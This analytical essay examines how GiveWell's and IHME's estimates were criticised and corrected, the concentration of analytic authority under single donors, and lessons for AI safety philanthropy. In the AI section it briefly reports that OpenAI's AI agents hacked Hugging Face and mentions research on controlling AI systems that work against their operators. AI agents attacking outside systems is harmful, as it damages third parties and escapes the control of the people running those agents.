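Alex Bates, who builds cost-effectiveness models for a pharmaceutical company, won one of the $5,000 prizes. Bates checked GiveWell's 2022 model cell by cell, then built a new version from the same data. For most charities, the two versions differed by no more than 35%. For the Against Malaria Foundation, the estimate doubled, from 10.5 to 21.2 times as cost-effective as cash.

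Bates attributed this difference to GiveWell, which appeared to have left malaria's indirect deaths out of its calculation for nets. Several entrants raised similar concerns. GiveWell called these concerns understandable but said none of the entrants had identified the precise problem. The calculation was poorly structured and confusing. GiveWell had fixed it internally several months earlier but had not yet published the correction.

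Even an expert with full access to the spreadsheet could apparently misread it badly enough to double an estimate. Publishing a model is of limited use if outsiders can't follow it. GiveWell's later review found that its main model for nets had grown to 225 lines and that complexity had caused at least two errors. GiveWell now also produces versions of 15–25 lines for its top charities.

Bates also found that the models treated households inconsistently. GiveWell divided the money from cash transfers among 4.7 people, but for deworming it doubled the extra income to allow for sharing within the household. GiveWell's own review later identified inconsistency between its models as a wider problem.

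### The Happier Lives Institute's objections

In its first critique of GiveWell, in July 2022, the Happier Lives Institute argued that any increase in income from childhood deworming should fade over time, whereas GiveWell assumed that it stayed constant. GiveWell accepted that this mattered and expected to lower its estimate for deworming by 10–30%. It thought the change would have affected $2–8 million of past funding.

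That November, McGuire, Plant and Dupret (2022) raised twelve more objections in *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* and calculated their effects in a modified copy of GiveWell's spreadsheet. Their main target was the assumption that children protected from malaria earn more as adults, which then accounted for 34% of the benefit of nets. Taken literally, GiveWell's figures implied that nets were four times as cost-effective at raising incomes as giving people money. McGuire et al. argued that the evidence came from places with more malaria and that GiveWell had overlooked other studies. Together, most of their proposed changes lowered the estimated value of nets by 29%.

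GiveWell conceded after the contest that it had not made its assumptions about these later benefits clear. It has since treated long-term income more consistently, and long-term income now makes up 20–30% of the benefits across its top charities, compared with 10–40% before. This is closer to what the Happier Lives Institute wanted, although GiveWell also had its own reasons for the revision.

Another objection shows how correcting one input at a time can mislead. McGuire and colleagues found that people who received GiveDirectly's cash were 70% richer than GiveWell assumed, and calculated that this made cash 38% less cost-effective. They may have been right about the recipients' incomes, but when GiveWell re-examined the whole programme two years later, it more than tripled its estimate of cash's cost-effectiveness.

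### How quickly errors came to light

| Error or dispute | Who noticed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| IHME's high figure for adult malaria deaths | WHO and other malaria experts | unresolved in 2020, eight years after publication |
| IHME's early COVID-19 projections | outside modellers | months |
| GiveWell's assumption that deworming's benefits don't fade | Happier Lives Institute | GiveWell agreed to revise it within months of the critique |
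| GiveWell's reliance on IHME alone for burden | GiveWell's red team | several years |
| GiveWell's assumption about nets from other sources | outside experts and GiveWell's staff | several years |

Outsiders quickly noticed that IHME's malaria figure was high because the WHO had its own estimate. But they could not examine IHME's calculations in full to resolve the disagreement, so it continued for years. Critics of GiveWell, by contrast, could point to a particular assumption, calculate its effect and ask for a reply.

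Part of the difference is size. One determined person can read GiveWell's model for nets, but IHME estimates hundreds of diseases in every country and uses some data that it can't legally or ethically publish. GiveWell also paid its critics, while IHME kept some of its own collaborators from seeing the data. And IHME's critics may worry about offending the Gates Foundation, which funds much of their field.

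Still, GiveWell's most persistent errors remained for years in spreadsheets that anyone could download. It assumed that only about 5% of people would get nets from other sources if there were no campaign, because that was true in trials about 30 years earlier. By 2024 it estimated that 23–29% of young children in four African countries would use nets from other sources without a campaign. This correction lowered its estimates of cost-effectiveness by 20–25% but did not change any grant.

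A critic could easily have seen the 5% in the spreadsheet, but would have needed to know how clinics in the DRC distribute nets to realise it was wrong. GiveWell learned this partly from malaria experts and people who run the programmes, and now considers it a mistake not to have talked to such people more often. Its staff spent 240 days at conferences and on site visits in 2024, up from 60 the year before. GiveWell believes this helped it avoid making about $4 million in grants.

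## The argument over concentrated analytic authority

Some of IHME's critics would object to its position even if its estimates were accurate. They think that one institute, financed mainly by one donor, has too much influence over what governments and charities believe about ill health. The critics make different parts of the case, which together run roughly as follows:

1. Whoever defines a measure influences which problems other people notice.
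2. One funder pays for the leading measure of ill health.
3. The same funder pays for programmes and judges them by that measure.
4. Many of the people best able to object depend on that funder's money.
5. Errors and value judgements in the measure therefore go unchallenged.

The first four steps are all true to some extent, but the conclusion holds only if they are largely true, and there is a serious reply to each.

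### Influence through expertise

Political scientists often define power as getting someone to do what they would not otherwise do. A drug company uses this kind of power when it refuses to invest in a country until the government changes its patent laws. In *Knowledge, moral claims and the exercise of power in global health*, Shiffman (2014) argued that IHME also exerts power when it publishes a new edition of the GBD, even though it gives no orders. He called power based on claims to expertise "epistemic" and power based on claims to moral authority "normative".

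In Shiffman's account, these kinds of power work by establishing certain people as advisers whom poor countries are supposed to need, and by supplying the categories everyone thinks in, such as burden of disease or cost-effectiveness. IHME may be leading people to discuss health in terms of burden rather than rights or the social causes of illness. Most of this influence is persuasion, which people tend to regard as harmless. Shiffman wanted researchers to ask how experts acquire this influence and who can hold them to account, as they would ask about a donor's money.

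He didn't conclude that IHME's influence was illegitimate. He saw no obvious reason to doubt its commitment to impartial science, and thought such efforts might be a great improvement on how people used to set priorities.

Shiffman and Shawar give a child's right to play as an example of what a measure can leave out. Governments may neglect it in favour of breastfeeding rates because it is hard to count whether children are able to play. Abdi and colleagues point to Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone before the Ebola epidemic of 2014–16. Figures for how many people received basic services looked adequate by international standards, but the countries had little capacity to diagnose an unfamiliar disease or cope with a surge of patients. This is a fair criticism of coverage figures, but less clearly one of IHME's burden estimates, which measure ill health rather than the strength of clinics.

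Defenders of the DALY reply that a common measure helps causes with few advocates. Abdi and colleagues accept this for mental illness. But they also claim that mental health and chronic pain don't register well in DALYs, which is hard to reconcile with that concession and with IHME's ranking of low back pain and depression as the two largest causes of years lived with disability. Their complaint is more convincing about things that aren't diseases, such as patients' trust in their clinic. Murray and Lopez (2017) themselves acknowledge that the GBD doesn't measure other critical dimensions of welfare.

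So the first step of the argument is right, but it applies to every measure, including the death counts that officials used before the DALY. The DALY also influences attention more than funding, since chronic diseases and mental disorders still receive a tiny share of disease-specific aid.

### One donor for a public good

Tichenor and Sridhar (2018), in *Global health disruptors*, warned about the "monopolisation of data". The Gates Foundation gave $3.3 billion for global health in 2017, tying the United Kingdom as the second-largest donor. It finances IHME, pays to make IHME's flagship papers free to read in The Lancet, and funds the WHO and other bodies that use the results. When the WHO and IHME agreed in 2018 to produce a single burden study, Tichenor and Sridhar thought the deal ensured that only IHME's data would be accepted worldwide.

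That prediction was wrong, because the WHO still publishes its own estimates. The word "monopoly" also fits the history badly, since IHME broke into a field that international agencies had dominated, and Mahajan describes the result as a "more plural" world of data. Her concern, as Shiffman and Shawar summarise it, is that IHME and similar institutions collect data from organisations in poor countries, whose governments then have to rely on those institutions to learn about their own populations. This dependence could grow under the foundation's 2026 grant. A minister who doubts IHME's national figure can often look up the WHO's, but many of the nearly 5,000 places in the expanded study will probably have no second estimate.

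Defenders of the foundation usually argue that it pays for a public good. Anyone can use a published estimate without paying, so each potential funder has a reason to wait for someone else to finance it. Shiffman and Shawar, who are among the critics, agree that health metrics are a public good. It's hard to name another donor who would have paid for the GBD on this scale. Without the foundation, the alternative would probably have been a smaller study by the WHO, not a large one with many funders.

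A smaller study might have been a reasonable use of money if the savings had gone into collecting data. *Assembling GHERG* (Rudan, Campbell and colleagues, 2015) argues that reliable data from neglected countries and diseases would improve accuracy more than increasingly sophisticated models would. Information on some of these countries and diseases, it reports, had not improved in 20 to 30 years. Some critics think the models make the lack of data worse, because ministries see IHME produce figures without local data and conclude that their own record-keeping isn't worth paying for. This is plausible, but Shiffman and Shawar, who report the concern, don't name a ministry that cut its budget for this reason. Many poor countries also had very incomplete records long before IHME existed.

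The other defence is that the WHO was never independent either. Mathers, who approved its statistics for years, remembers only one occasion when senior managers did not fully resist a government's pressure to change a figure. The WHO had no data for that country and had used a value imputed by IHME. The case supports both sides. A member state did influence a statistic, as Murray had warned, but it succeeded because the WHO had relied on an IHME estimate it couldn't fully defend.

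The WHO faces pressure from philanthropists as well as governments. According to Pisani and Kok, these donors provide more than three-quarters of its budget as voluntary contributions and ask for data that suit their own interests. National statistics have the same problem. An Asian health official told researchers that it was hard to interpret data in a way that went against a national policy of expanding HIV treatment. The UN agencies have reduced the problem by bringing in outside experts on subjects such as child deaths, and *Global estimates of country health indicators* credits this with adding some independence. Every available producer of estimates depends on somebody with an interest in the results, so it is more realistic to aim for several producers that depend on different people than for one with no ties.

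### A funder that uses its own figures

Abdi and colleagues call the third step "structural circularity" because the Gates Foundation pays for the estimates it uses to choose and judge its own grants. They conclude that nobody can separate the governance of health data from that of health funding while one donor is so important to both.

The foundation's conflict of interest is much more serious when it uses the figures to report what its spending achieved than when it uses them to choose where to spend, but this argument treats the two uses as equally risky. The foundation has a strong reason to want accurate estimates when choosing where to spend, because a wrong number would waste its money. Once the money is spent, a flattering estimate of the results would help it more than an accurate one. IHME's record is consistent with this distinction, since its global rankings have often made the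 foundation's priorities look strange, while the more worrying allegations concern work in which the foundation had a direct interest.

Funders can interfere with research without changing a number. In *When ethics and politics collide in donor-funded global health research*, Storeng and Palmer (2019) describe their experience of censorship while evaluating a global health programme. They say it reflects a broader trend in which donors and the organisations running programmes deliberately use ethical and methodological objections to undermine essential research. An outsider would find this difficult to detect, because a funder that wants to suppress a result might raise the same objections as one that has found a real flaw. Storeng and Palmer are parties to the dispute, but their account suggests looking for pressure in studies that were delayed or never published, as well as in published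 figures.

Abdi and colleagues want independent measurement bodies with several funders and democratic governance. Having several funders would help, because losing one would no longer threaten the institution. Democratic governance is harder to arrange. It could mean control by governments, but that would bring back the problem at the WHO, where the people in charge include those whose performance the figures reveal. Control by patients or the public would require a way to choose their representatives, which Abdi and colleagues don't settle.

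### Who can afford to object

The political scientist Sophie Harman suggested in 2015 that public criticism of the Gates Foundation was rare because "everyone is scared of challenging Gates" (Queen Mary University of London, 2015). The UNICEF official who feared losing polio money is one example of this fear. Harman was explaining why press coverage was mostly favourable even though many political scientists and development scholars were sceptical in academic journals, which reached only a small audience.

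Shiffman and Shawar call this an uneven playing field. IHME has hundreds of millions of dollars and a close relationship with The Lancet, while its critics have little funding and mostly publish in specialised journals of anthropology, sociology and development. The Lancet may also gain commercially, because other researchers cite the GBD papers very often and citations raise a journal's standing.

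The fifth step of the argument is too strong as it stands, because people can clearly challenge IHME. The Lancet published Shiffman and Shawar's own article as well as Storeng and Palmer's complaint about censorship, and scientists disputed IHME's malaria estimate very publicly. Shiffman and Shawar also had financial support from the Open Society Foundations, the philanthropy of the investor George Soros, so these critics could draw on a billionaire's money too. The weaker claim that IHME can often leave a challenge unanswered still stands.

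Shiffman and Shawar take three conditions for accountability from scholars of global governance. An institution should report openly on its decisions, the people it affects should have some check on its behaviour, and it should face consequences when it does harm. They think several major health metrics organisations fall short on all three, though they don't go through the evidence for each organisation.

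IHME has made the most progress on openness, since it now publishes much of its code and more detail about its sources. It does worse on the second condition. The WHO usually gives governments about a month to comment on their figures before it publishes them. IHME has thousands of outside collaborators, and an Independent Advisory Committee to the GBD helped write *Making sense of health estimates* (2015), but advisers can't stop a publication or block an appointment. The Gates Foundation is the party with contractual power over IHME. Whether IHME faces consequences also depends largely on the foundation, which gave the institute its largest grant six years after the misleading COVID-19 projections. The foundation may reasonably have judged that the rest of the work deserved support, but the people those projections misled had no part in the decision.

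Shiffman and Shawar recommend developing global estimates and national record-keeping together. They suggest a "metrics Hippocratic Oath", under which producers of estimates would consider what harm their figures might cause before publishing them. They also want more competing producers, and more respect for research that can't be reduced to indicators, such as long-term fieldwork in clinics and villages.

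The proposal about record-keeping is the most useful, partly because it would also improve IHME's estimates. An oath would be hard to enforce, but a funder could require that money for modelling a place be matched with money for counting births and deaths there. Pisani and Kok give a reason to do this before producing more local figures: a standard model smooths out the local differences that matter most to planners, so applying it to small areas with poor data multiplies the likely errors.

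### Several estimates or one

Igor Rudan and Kit Yee Chan of the University of Edinburgh argued in The Lancet in 2015 that health metrics needed both collaboration and competition. In an editorial that year, they and their colleagues wrote that two or three estimates from independent groups are more informative than one, especially if the groups reveal their methods. They expected the estimates to converge eventually on a reliable set if everyone followed the new reporting guidelines.

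They write that few outsiders understood the size of IHME's task, so it might reasonably want to refine its data before showing them to everyone. But they think the research community will struggle to accept IHME's estimates fully until other groups can replicate them, and that IHME has the most to gain from that replication. They were also promoting their own network, which would fill gaps where data were scarce and share all its inputs. This gave them a stake in the conclusion, though their argument doesn't depend on it.

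The argument's weak point is its assumption that the estimates are independent, because agreement is good evidence only when estimates come from different data. Suppose, with invented figures, that two groups each typically miss the true number of deaths by 40%. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two estimates will typically miss by about 28%. If both rely largely on the same surveys, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average will still miss by about 38%. The second estimate then adds very little, and the close agreement makes both look more reliable than they are.

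Competing estimates also create a problem for the officials who have to use them. A Latin American health official, quoted by Pisani and Kok, said it was impossible to tell parliament that an indicator was "either 40% or 100%", so the ministry picked one number and presented it as certain. The official was discussing the uncertainty within a single estimate, but rival estimates cause the same problem.

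The UN agencies had this problem before IHME existed, when four of them published separate figures for child deaths in each country in the early 2000s. In 2004 they set up a joint group to produce a single set. This made ministries' work easier, but it also removed a comparison that might have revealed mistakes. When IHME later published its own figures, comparison became possible again, but the confusion also returned.

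A ministry can adopt one official figure, drawing on the work of global estimators, while they continue to compete over methods. Indonesia's experience with HIV suggests how. The government had largely ignored estimates made in Geneva because it had taken no part in producing them. The health ministry then led a national process in which academics, non-governmental organisations, the police and the narcotics board contributed data, argued about methods and agreed on a result that was widely accepted.

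This arrangement requires people who can examine the competing models, and the poorest countries have the fewest such people. It would help those countries if IHME and the WHO explained in plain language why their figures for a country differ. Without that explanation, a minister with two conflicting estimates may know that at least one is wrong but not which.

### The argument over GiveWell

GiveWell faces a similar dispute, but its critics focus less on who can check its numbers than on what its model leaves out. In 2015 the economist Angus Deaton, who won the Nobel prize later that year, criticised effective altruism in Boston Review. Effective altruism is the movement, closely associated with GiveWell, that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Deaton argued that evaluators look at what a programme does for its recipients and ignore how foreign money changes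 the relationship between a government and its citizens. When foreigners pay for a country's clinics, its ruler has less need of his people's taxes and consent. His example was Rwanda, whose president he accused of using improvements in child health to win foreign support for an oppressive government.

Emily Clough, a political scientist, described a more local version of this problem in *Effective Altruism's Political Blind Spot* (2015). When a charity offers a better service than the state, the families most able to complain may switch to the charity's. Officials then face less pressure, and the public service may deteriorate for those who remain. A trial that compares the two groups could make the charity look better, because the people it didn't help would be worse off than before.

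In *The Lack of Controversy Over Well-Targeted Aid*, also published in 2015, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky replied to critics of aid by pointing out that Deaton himself credits health campaigns against particular diseases with saving millions of lives. Deaton's objection is therefore weaker against mosquito nets than against money that passes through a government's budget. Clough's objection also depends on the programme. New Incentives pays mothers to bring their children to existing clinics, so it sends people towards the service they might otherwise abandon.

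But neither reply solves the problem at GiveWell's present size. GiveWell now expects to pay for about two-thirds of the DRC's net campaigns. Its model can subtract money that a government moves elsewhere, but it has no comparable way to count a government becoming less accountable for malaria, and nobody has a good estimate of the size of that effect. Leaving the effect out treats it as zero, which is probably too low, but any other figure would be largely a guess.

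The philosopher Leif Wenar focused on responsibility in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (2024). He accused GiveWell of publicising the lives its charities save much more prominently than the harm they might do, and asked who answers to poor people when a programme goes wrong. GiveWell's models do deduct for some harms, such as the damage if New Incentives stopped its payments. This partly answers his first criticism, but not his question about responsibility. GiveWell can survey people in Ghana and Kenya about their values, but those people can't replace its staff or redirect its donors' money if they think it has chosen badly.

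### An evaluator with one very large donor

In *GiveWell*, the last part of a series of blog posts, Benjamin Ross Hoffman criticised GiveWell's relationship with Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. GiveWell had designed its process to tell many small donors which charities could use more money. It then gained a donor with more money than all its top charities needed, and began advising that donor on how much to give them. Hoffman thought GiveWell was taking the donor's interests into account while presenting itself to everyone else as a neutral judge, which he called "a massive conflict of interest". He wanted GiveWell either to base its advice purely on its own values or to openly become a department of the donor's organisation.

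Hoffman also worried about donors who only partly trust their advisers. If you leave your car with a mechanic, the quality of the repair depends on how well you chose him. Standing over him and asking questions may prevent fraud and will make you feel more in control, but it won't make him any better at fixing cars, and he will start to do the repairs he can justify to you. Hoffman feared that Open Philanthropy's staff would similarly recommend grants they could persuade Good Ventures to accept, instead of the ones they thought best. The same concern applies to IHME, whose funder required yearly results and could approve its senior appointments.

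Hoffman also thought GiveWell held itself to a lower standard than it applied to charities. GiveWell normally avoided recommending more money than a charity could use soon. Yet Good Ventures was holding back billions for Open Philanthropy to allocate later, which by the same test implied that Open Philanthropy had room for $10 billion. One reply is that a donor can give saved money to a charity next year but usually can't take back a grant. Hoffman accepted that waiting has value but wanted somebody to calculate it. For example, if the reason for waiting was a 5% chance of a much better opportunity, the donor should compare 5% of that opportunity's value with the good the money could do now.

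Open Philanthropy's separation from GiveWell in 2017 partly achieved what he had asked for. GiveWell also has many other donors, so Good Ventures can't simply dictate its advice. But the dependence has returned on a larger scale. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, allocated $1 billion for 2026, nearly three times as much as GiveWell granted in all of 2024. That money helped GiveWell to lower its funding bar. One couple's wealth therefore affects which charities qualify, even if GiveWell makes every estimate in its model honestly.

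### Wrong numbers, disputed values and missing rivals

Critics of both organisations often combine three complaints that need different remedies: that an estimate is wrong, that it rests on values the people affected don't share, and that nobody else can produce one.

| Complaint | At IHME | At GiveWell | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number is wrong | Deaths from malaria among adults | The old assumption that few people get nets from other sources | Better data, and access to the model |
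| People don't share its values | One set of disability weights for the whole world | The weight of 116 for a young child's death | A say for the people affected, and results under several sets of values |
| Nobody else can produce one | Outsiders can't rerun the full study | Critics can rebuild the model but can't replace the grants | A second producer or funder with enough money |

Fixing one problem can leave the others unsolved. The WHO provides a check on IHME's count of deaths, but it uses IHME's disability weights for most conditions. A disagreement between them can reveal a mistake about malaria deaths, but their agreement about the burden of depression is little evidence that people with depression would accept the weight. And if IHME let every country choose its own weights, it would still not know how many people had died in places without records.

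Abdi and colleagues cite two research teams' different estimates for tuberculosis as a sign of "methodological failure", and they also object to the concentration of authority in a few northern institutions. But if more institutions produced estimates, there would be more such disagreements. Someone who wants pluralism has to accept them, at least until better data show which estimates were right.

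None of these remedies would settle the dispute over what makes an institution's power legitimate. Rushton (2015), in *The politics of researching global health politics*, distinguishes between judging an institution by how it makes decisions and judging it by its results. He prefers the first test and so distrusts the power of very rich people in global health, but he accepts that others will consider the Gates Foundation legitimate because of what it achieves. If a million children survive because of a programme they had no say in, the two tests give different answers, and a more accurate count of the children won't change that. Rushton also asks what critics would do if they decided that the foundation's power was illegitimate, whether they would drive its money out of global health, try to make it more accountable, or put up with it for the good it does.

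## What carries over to AI safety

AI safety research aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and some researchers worry that such systems could kill everyone. Many researchers in the field work at non-profits that depend on donations. The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, which mainly spends the fortune of Moskovitz and Tuna. It pays other organisations to measure its field, as the Gates Foundation does, and its staff also write their own analysis, as GiveWell's do. Several lessons from global health therefore apply directly, but AI safety has no death register to check estimates of catastrophe against, and many of its grantees are experts on the questions their funder is trying to answer.

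### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety research, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It is hurrying partly because it thinks transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, may arrive within a few years. It also expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready to use their money.

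The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of philanthropic grantmakers compiled in mid-2026, gives a rough idea of its share.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
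| SFF, funded by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Six smaller funders | about $30 million | about $60 million | 8 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the money in 2025 and will provide about 56% in 2026. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gave it to another. Coefficient Giving's own total for 2025 is lower than the list's figure for it, perhaps because its total leaves out policy work. Using the lower total would reduce its share to about 70%. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million seems to cover biosecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. Without that money, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 would be about 65%. The list leaves out government funding and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

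Coefficient Giving employs nearly two-thirds of the staff in the table, so judgement about what to fund may remain concentrated even as the money comes from more sources. The OpenAI Foundation has two people to give away $250 million. A funder with so few staff will probably rely on somebody else's opinion of which organisations are good, and Coefficient Giving already advises other donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025. An organisation with three funders could therefore still depend on one team's assessment.

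Some newer funders think differently from the main donor, Moskovitz. Tallinn's stated priorities include liability laws, speed limits and off-switches for AI. Others are not fully independent of Moskovitz. Lightcone Commons, a fund launched in 2026, gets part of its initial money from him.

Much larger sums may come from people made rich by AI. EA Funds, which is starting a new fund for the field, cites an estimate that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to intended giving across all causes. The co-founders of Anthropic, a leading AI company, have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* raises the worry that giving by Anthropic's workforce could become the main income of the organisations meant to oversee the company. Such giving would make the field less dependent on one couple, but it would recreate the conflict of interest that Murray saw at the WHO.

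### The forecasts and measurements it pays for

Epoch AI publishes data on how quickly AI is improving and tests what AI systems can do. Coefficient Giving has renewed its support with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave in the previous four, and Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. Coefficient Giving describes Epoch as "a public source of truth on the trajectory of AI", which is close to what Gates wanted IHME to be for global health.

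Coefficient Giving has also approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies, among other things, how to keep control of AI systems that might be working against the people running them. Redwood's chief scientist helped conduct an independent investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another Coefficient Giving grant paid for METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, and the research institute RAND to develop new ways of assessing dangerous capabilities together.

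All of that work is funder-financed. The funder's staff have also written their own reports, which are funder-authored. These include Ajeya Cotra's on when transformative AI might arrive and Joseph Carlsmith's on whether power-seeking AI could end human control of the future. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, said in its introduction to a collection of staff writings that it had no institutional view on AI and that its staff and grantees often disagreed.

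An AI safety group can't look up an official probability of catastrophe from its main funder the way a charity can look up GiveWell's funding bar of 6. This gives researchers some freedom because they have no figure to match, but it may also make pressure harder to see. Applicants have to work out what the grantmakers believe from conversations and past grants, much as IHME, by one former employee's account, tried to guess what story the Gates Foundation wanted.

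### Six conditions side by side

The next table compares the three cases. The comparison and the verdicts in the last column are inferences from separate evidence about each field. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter by Campos and Schiff, compares AI safety mainly with the environmental and animal welfare movements.

| Condition | Gates Foundation and IHME | GiveWell | Coefficient Giving and AI safety | Does the lesson carry over? |
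|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder's share of the money | Joint second-largest donor to global health in 2017 | About two-thirds of the DRC's net campaigns | About 72% of philanthropic money in 2025, perhaps 56% in 2026 | Holds |
| Who writes the analysis | A separate institute | The grantmaker's staff | Both | Weakens, as there is no official number |
| Whether events can correct it | Yes, where somebody counts deaths | Partly, through trials and surveys | Yes for capabilities, hardly at all for catastrophe | Fails for catastrophe |
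| Rival estimators | The WHO and other UN bodies | Critics who can rebuild the model | Several, some with the same funder | Weakens |
| Openness | Much code, fewer datasets | Full spreadsheets | Much public research, some unpublished grants | Holds |
| Other sources of money | Governments and other donors | Depends on the charity | Growing quickly | Weakens over time |

### Depending on one funder

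The UNICEF official who kept quiet about IHME worked for an agency with many other donors. An AI safety organisation that loses Coefficient Giving's funding has fewer other funders to turn to, so its staff have at least as much reason to be careful about what they say. They will have less reason if the new money arrives and the new funders decide for themselves whom to support.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lost funding that had supported much of its research over the previous 18 months when Good Ventures decided to stop funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. According to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, another foundation promised to sustain Rethink Priorities' insect welfare work through 2026, but other projects had no secure funding. The post also estimates, speculatively, that the change cost the organisation significant funding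 for research on digital sentience, the possibility that AI systems could have experiences.

Rethink Priorities looked for other donors instead of dropping the subjects, which is some evidence that it believed in the work and wasn't doing it only to please Good Ventures. GiveDirectly, which had a much more secure base of donors, did something similar when GiveWell ranked cash below mosquito nets.

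The decision also came from the donors rather than the analysts. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore research on whether digital minds could matter morally, but Good Ventures didn't plan to fund it. Open Philanthropy's leaders said at the time that relying so heavily on one donor was a structural risk and that the fields they supported needed other donors.

Individual AI safety researchers have an alternative to philanthropic funding that health workers mostly lack, because AI companies pay very high salaries for similar skills. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to ask for bigger budgets partly so that they can compete with those salaries. A researcher who falls out with the main philanthropic funder may do well financially, but the most likely new employer is a company whose systems the researcher used to examine from outside.

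### What events can correct

Daily death counts showed within months that IHME's early COVID-19 projections were wrong. Nobody can test a probability of AI catastrophe that way. A catastrophe might leave nobody alive to learn from it, and ten years without one might be only weak evidence for one forecast over another. Suppose, with invented figures, that one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If none happens, the first had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second had given it 99%. Somebody who had trusted them equally should then be 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%, confident that the second was right, up from 50%.

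Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do are much easier to score. Suppose the same two people forecast whether AI will pass each of 20 tests by a certain date. The first gives every test a 60% chance, the second gives each 30%, and AI passes 12 of them. If the results are independent, this outcome is about 47 times as likely on the first forecaster's figures as on the second's. Real tests aren't independent, since one better model may pass many at once, so the evidence would be weaker. It would still distinguish between the two forecasters far better than ten quiet years would.

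People in the field respond to this kind of evidence. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner than before, largely because AI capabilities have improved rapidly, coding agents have spread, and AI companies' revenue has grown.

But being right about capabilities doesn't make someone right about danger. Campos and Schiff point out that extinction would be unique and irreversible, so the field has few or no outcomes to learn from. Even if no catastrophe happens, it is hard to tell which grant helped prevent one. Funders have to rely on indirect signs of success, which they choose based on what they already believe causes catastrophe. Environmental groups, by contrast, can measure carbon dioxide or the quality of a river.

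In AI safety, people can disagree about whether a grant did good or harm long after they have seen the result. For example, Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million. Critics say this helped OpenAI succeed and so accelerated a dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say in OpenAI's approach to safety. GiveWell has a similar problem when it asks whether the Global Fund would have bought the same nets anyway, but both sides of that argument agree that nets are good.

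Grantees have the same difficulty. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation that supports the AI safety community, closed one of its core programmes because of serious doubts about whether its effects had been positive or negative, since the programme might have helped to speed up AI. Campos and Schiff's account doesn't mention a funder's number as a reason for the closure. New Incentives had an easier decision, because it could see that one programme had a weaker estimate than another.

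In global health, the best response to a doubtful estimate was usually to collect more data. The same is true for estimates of AI capabilities, but largely not for estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Disputes over that probability have to rely on argument, so it matters more than in global health whether the people best placed to argue feel free to do so.

### Grantees who make the estimates

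The Against Malaria Foundation can tell GiveWell how many people sleep under its nets, but it can't produce its own estimate of malaria deaths in Chad. Most health charities can likewise correct a funder about their own programmes but have to take disease burden figures more or less on trust. In AI safety, many grantees are researchers who produce the field's figures or can challenge them, so each kind of influence works differently there.

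Grantees can persuade funders. If Coefficient Giving and Epoch agree on how fast AI is improving, it may be because Coefficient Giving read Epoch's data. The field's central worry also came from researchers. Campos and Schiff trace it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. MIRI turned to the risks in 2005, after its staff realised that a system much cleverer than people might do them great harm. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford wrote most of the influential early work. Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk began in 2016, so it can't have caused that worry.

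Open Philanthropy may have helped to change which beliefs about AI safety were most common. MIRI and the Oxford institute thought that making AI safe was extremely difficult and that progress might suddenly accelerate. From about 2015, another group gained influence, which included Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. This group expected AI to improve more gradually and thought that experiments with existing systems could make it safer. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million, which in Campos and Schiff's view allowed it to "express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels".

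Selection explains this shift at least as well as persuasion or pressure does. The money paid for many new organisations and for training young researchers, so one school of thought could grow without anyone in the other changing their mind. Open Philanthropy also helped fund MIRI and the Oxford institute, and Yudkowsky still argues for halting the development of advanced AI. Another new influence was Elon Musk, who in 2015 gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, another organisation working on AI risk, and co-founded OpenAI.

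Funder pressure would do more damage in AI safety than in global health. A health charity that gives in to its funder may run a different programme, but IHME's count of deaths stays the same. When a forecaster gives in, the forecast itself changes, and readers who think they are getting a second opinion would be getting the funder's opinion. Kochi had a similar fear when he complained that malaria scientists with linked funding were reviewing one another's work.

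Selection can also distort surveys of expert opinion. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 researchers are evenly split on whether AI threatens human survival. A funder that believes it does gives grants to 40 researchers who agree and 10 who don't, and the other 50 move to other subjects. A survey of the people still in the field would find that 80% share the funder's view, although nobody has changed their mind or felt any pressure. The survey would not be independent support for that view, because the funder's own grant decisions partly produced the result.

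A funder of mosquito nets does little harm by selecting like-minded organisations, because a net protects a child whatever the charity's staff believe about cost-effectiveness. A funder of AI safety research has to be more careful, because it is paying partly for its grantees' beliefs. The field's main protection is that grantees have the expertise to publish a detailed rebuttal when they think the funder has misread the evidence. A charity distributing vitamin A usually couldn't do that about child mortality.

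### What people in the field report

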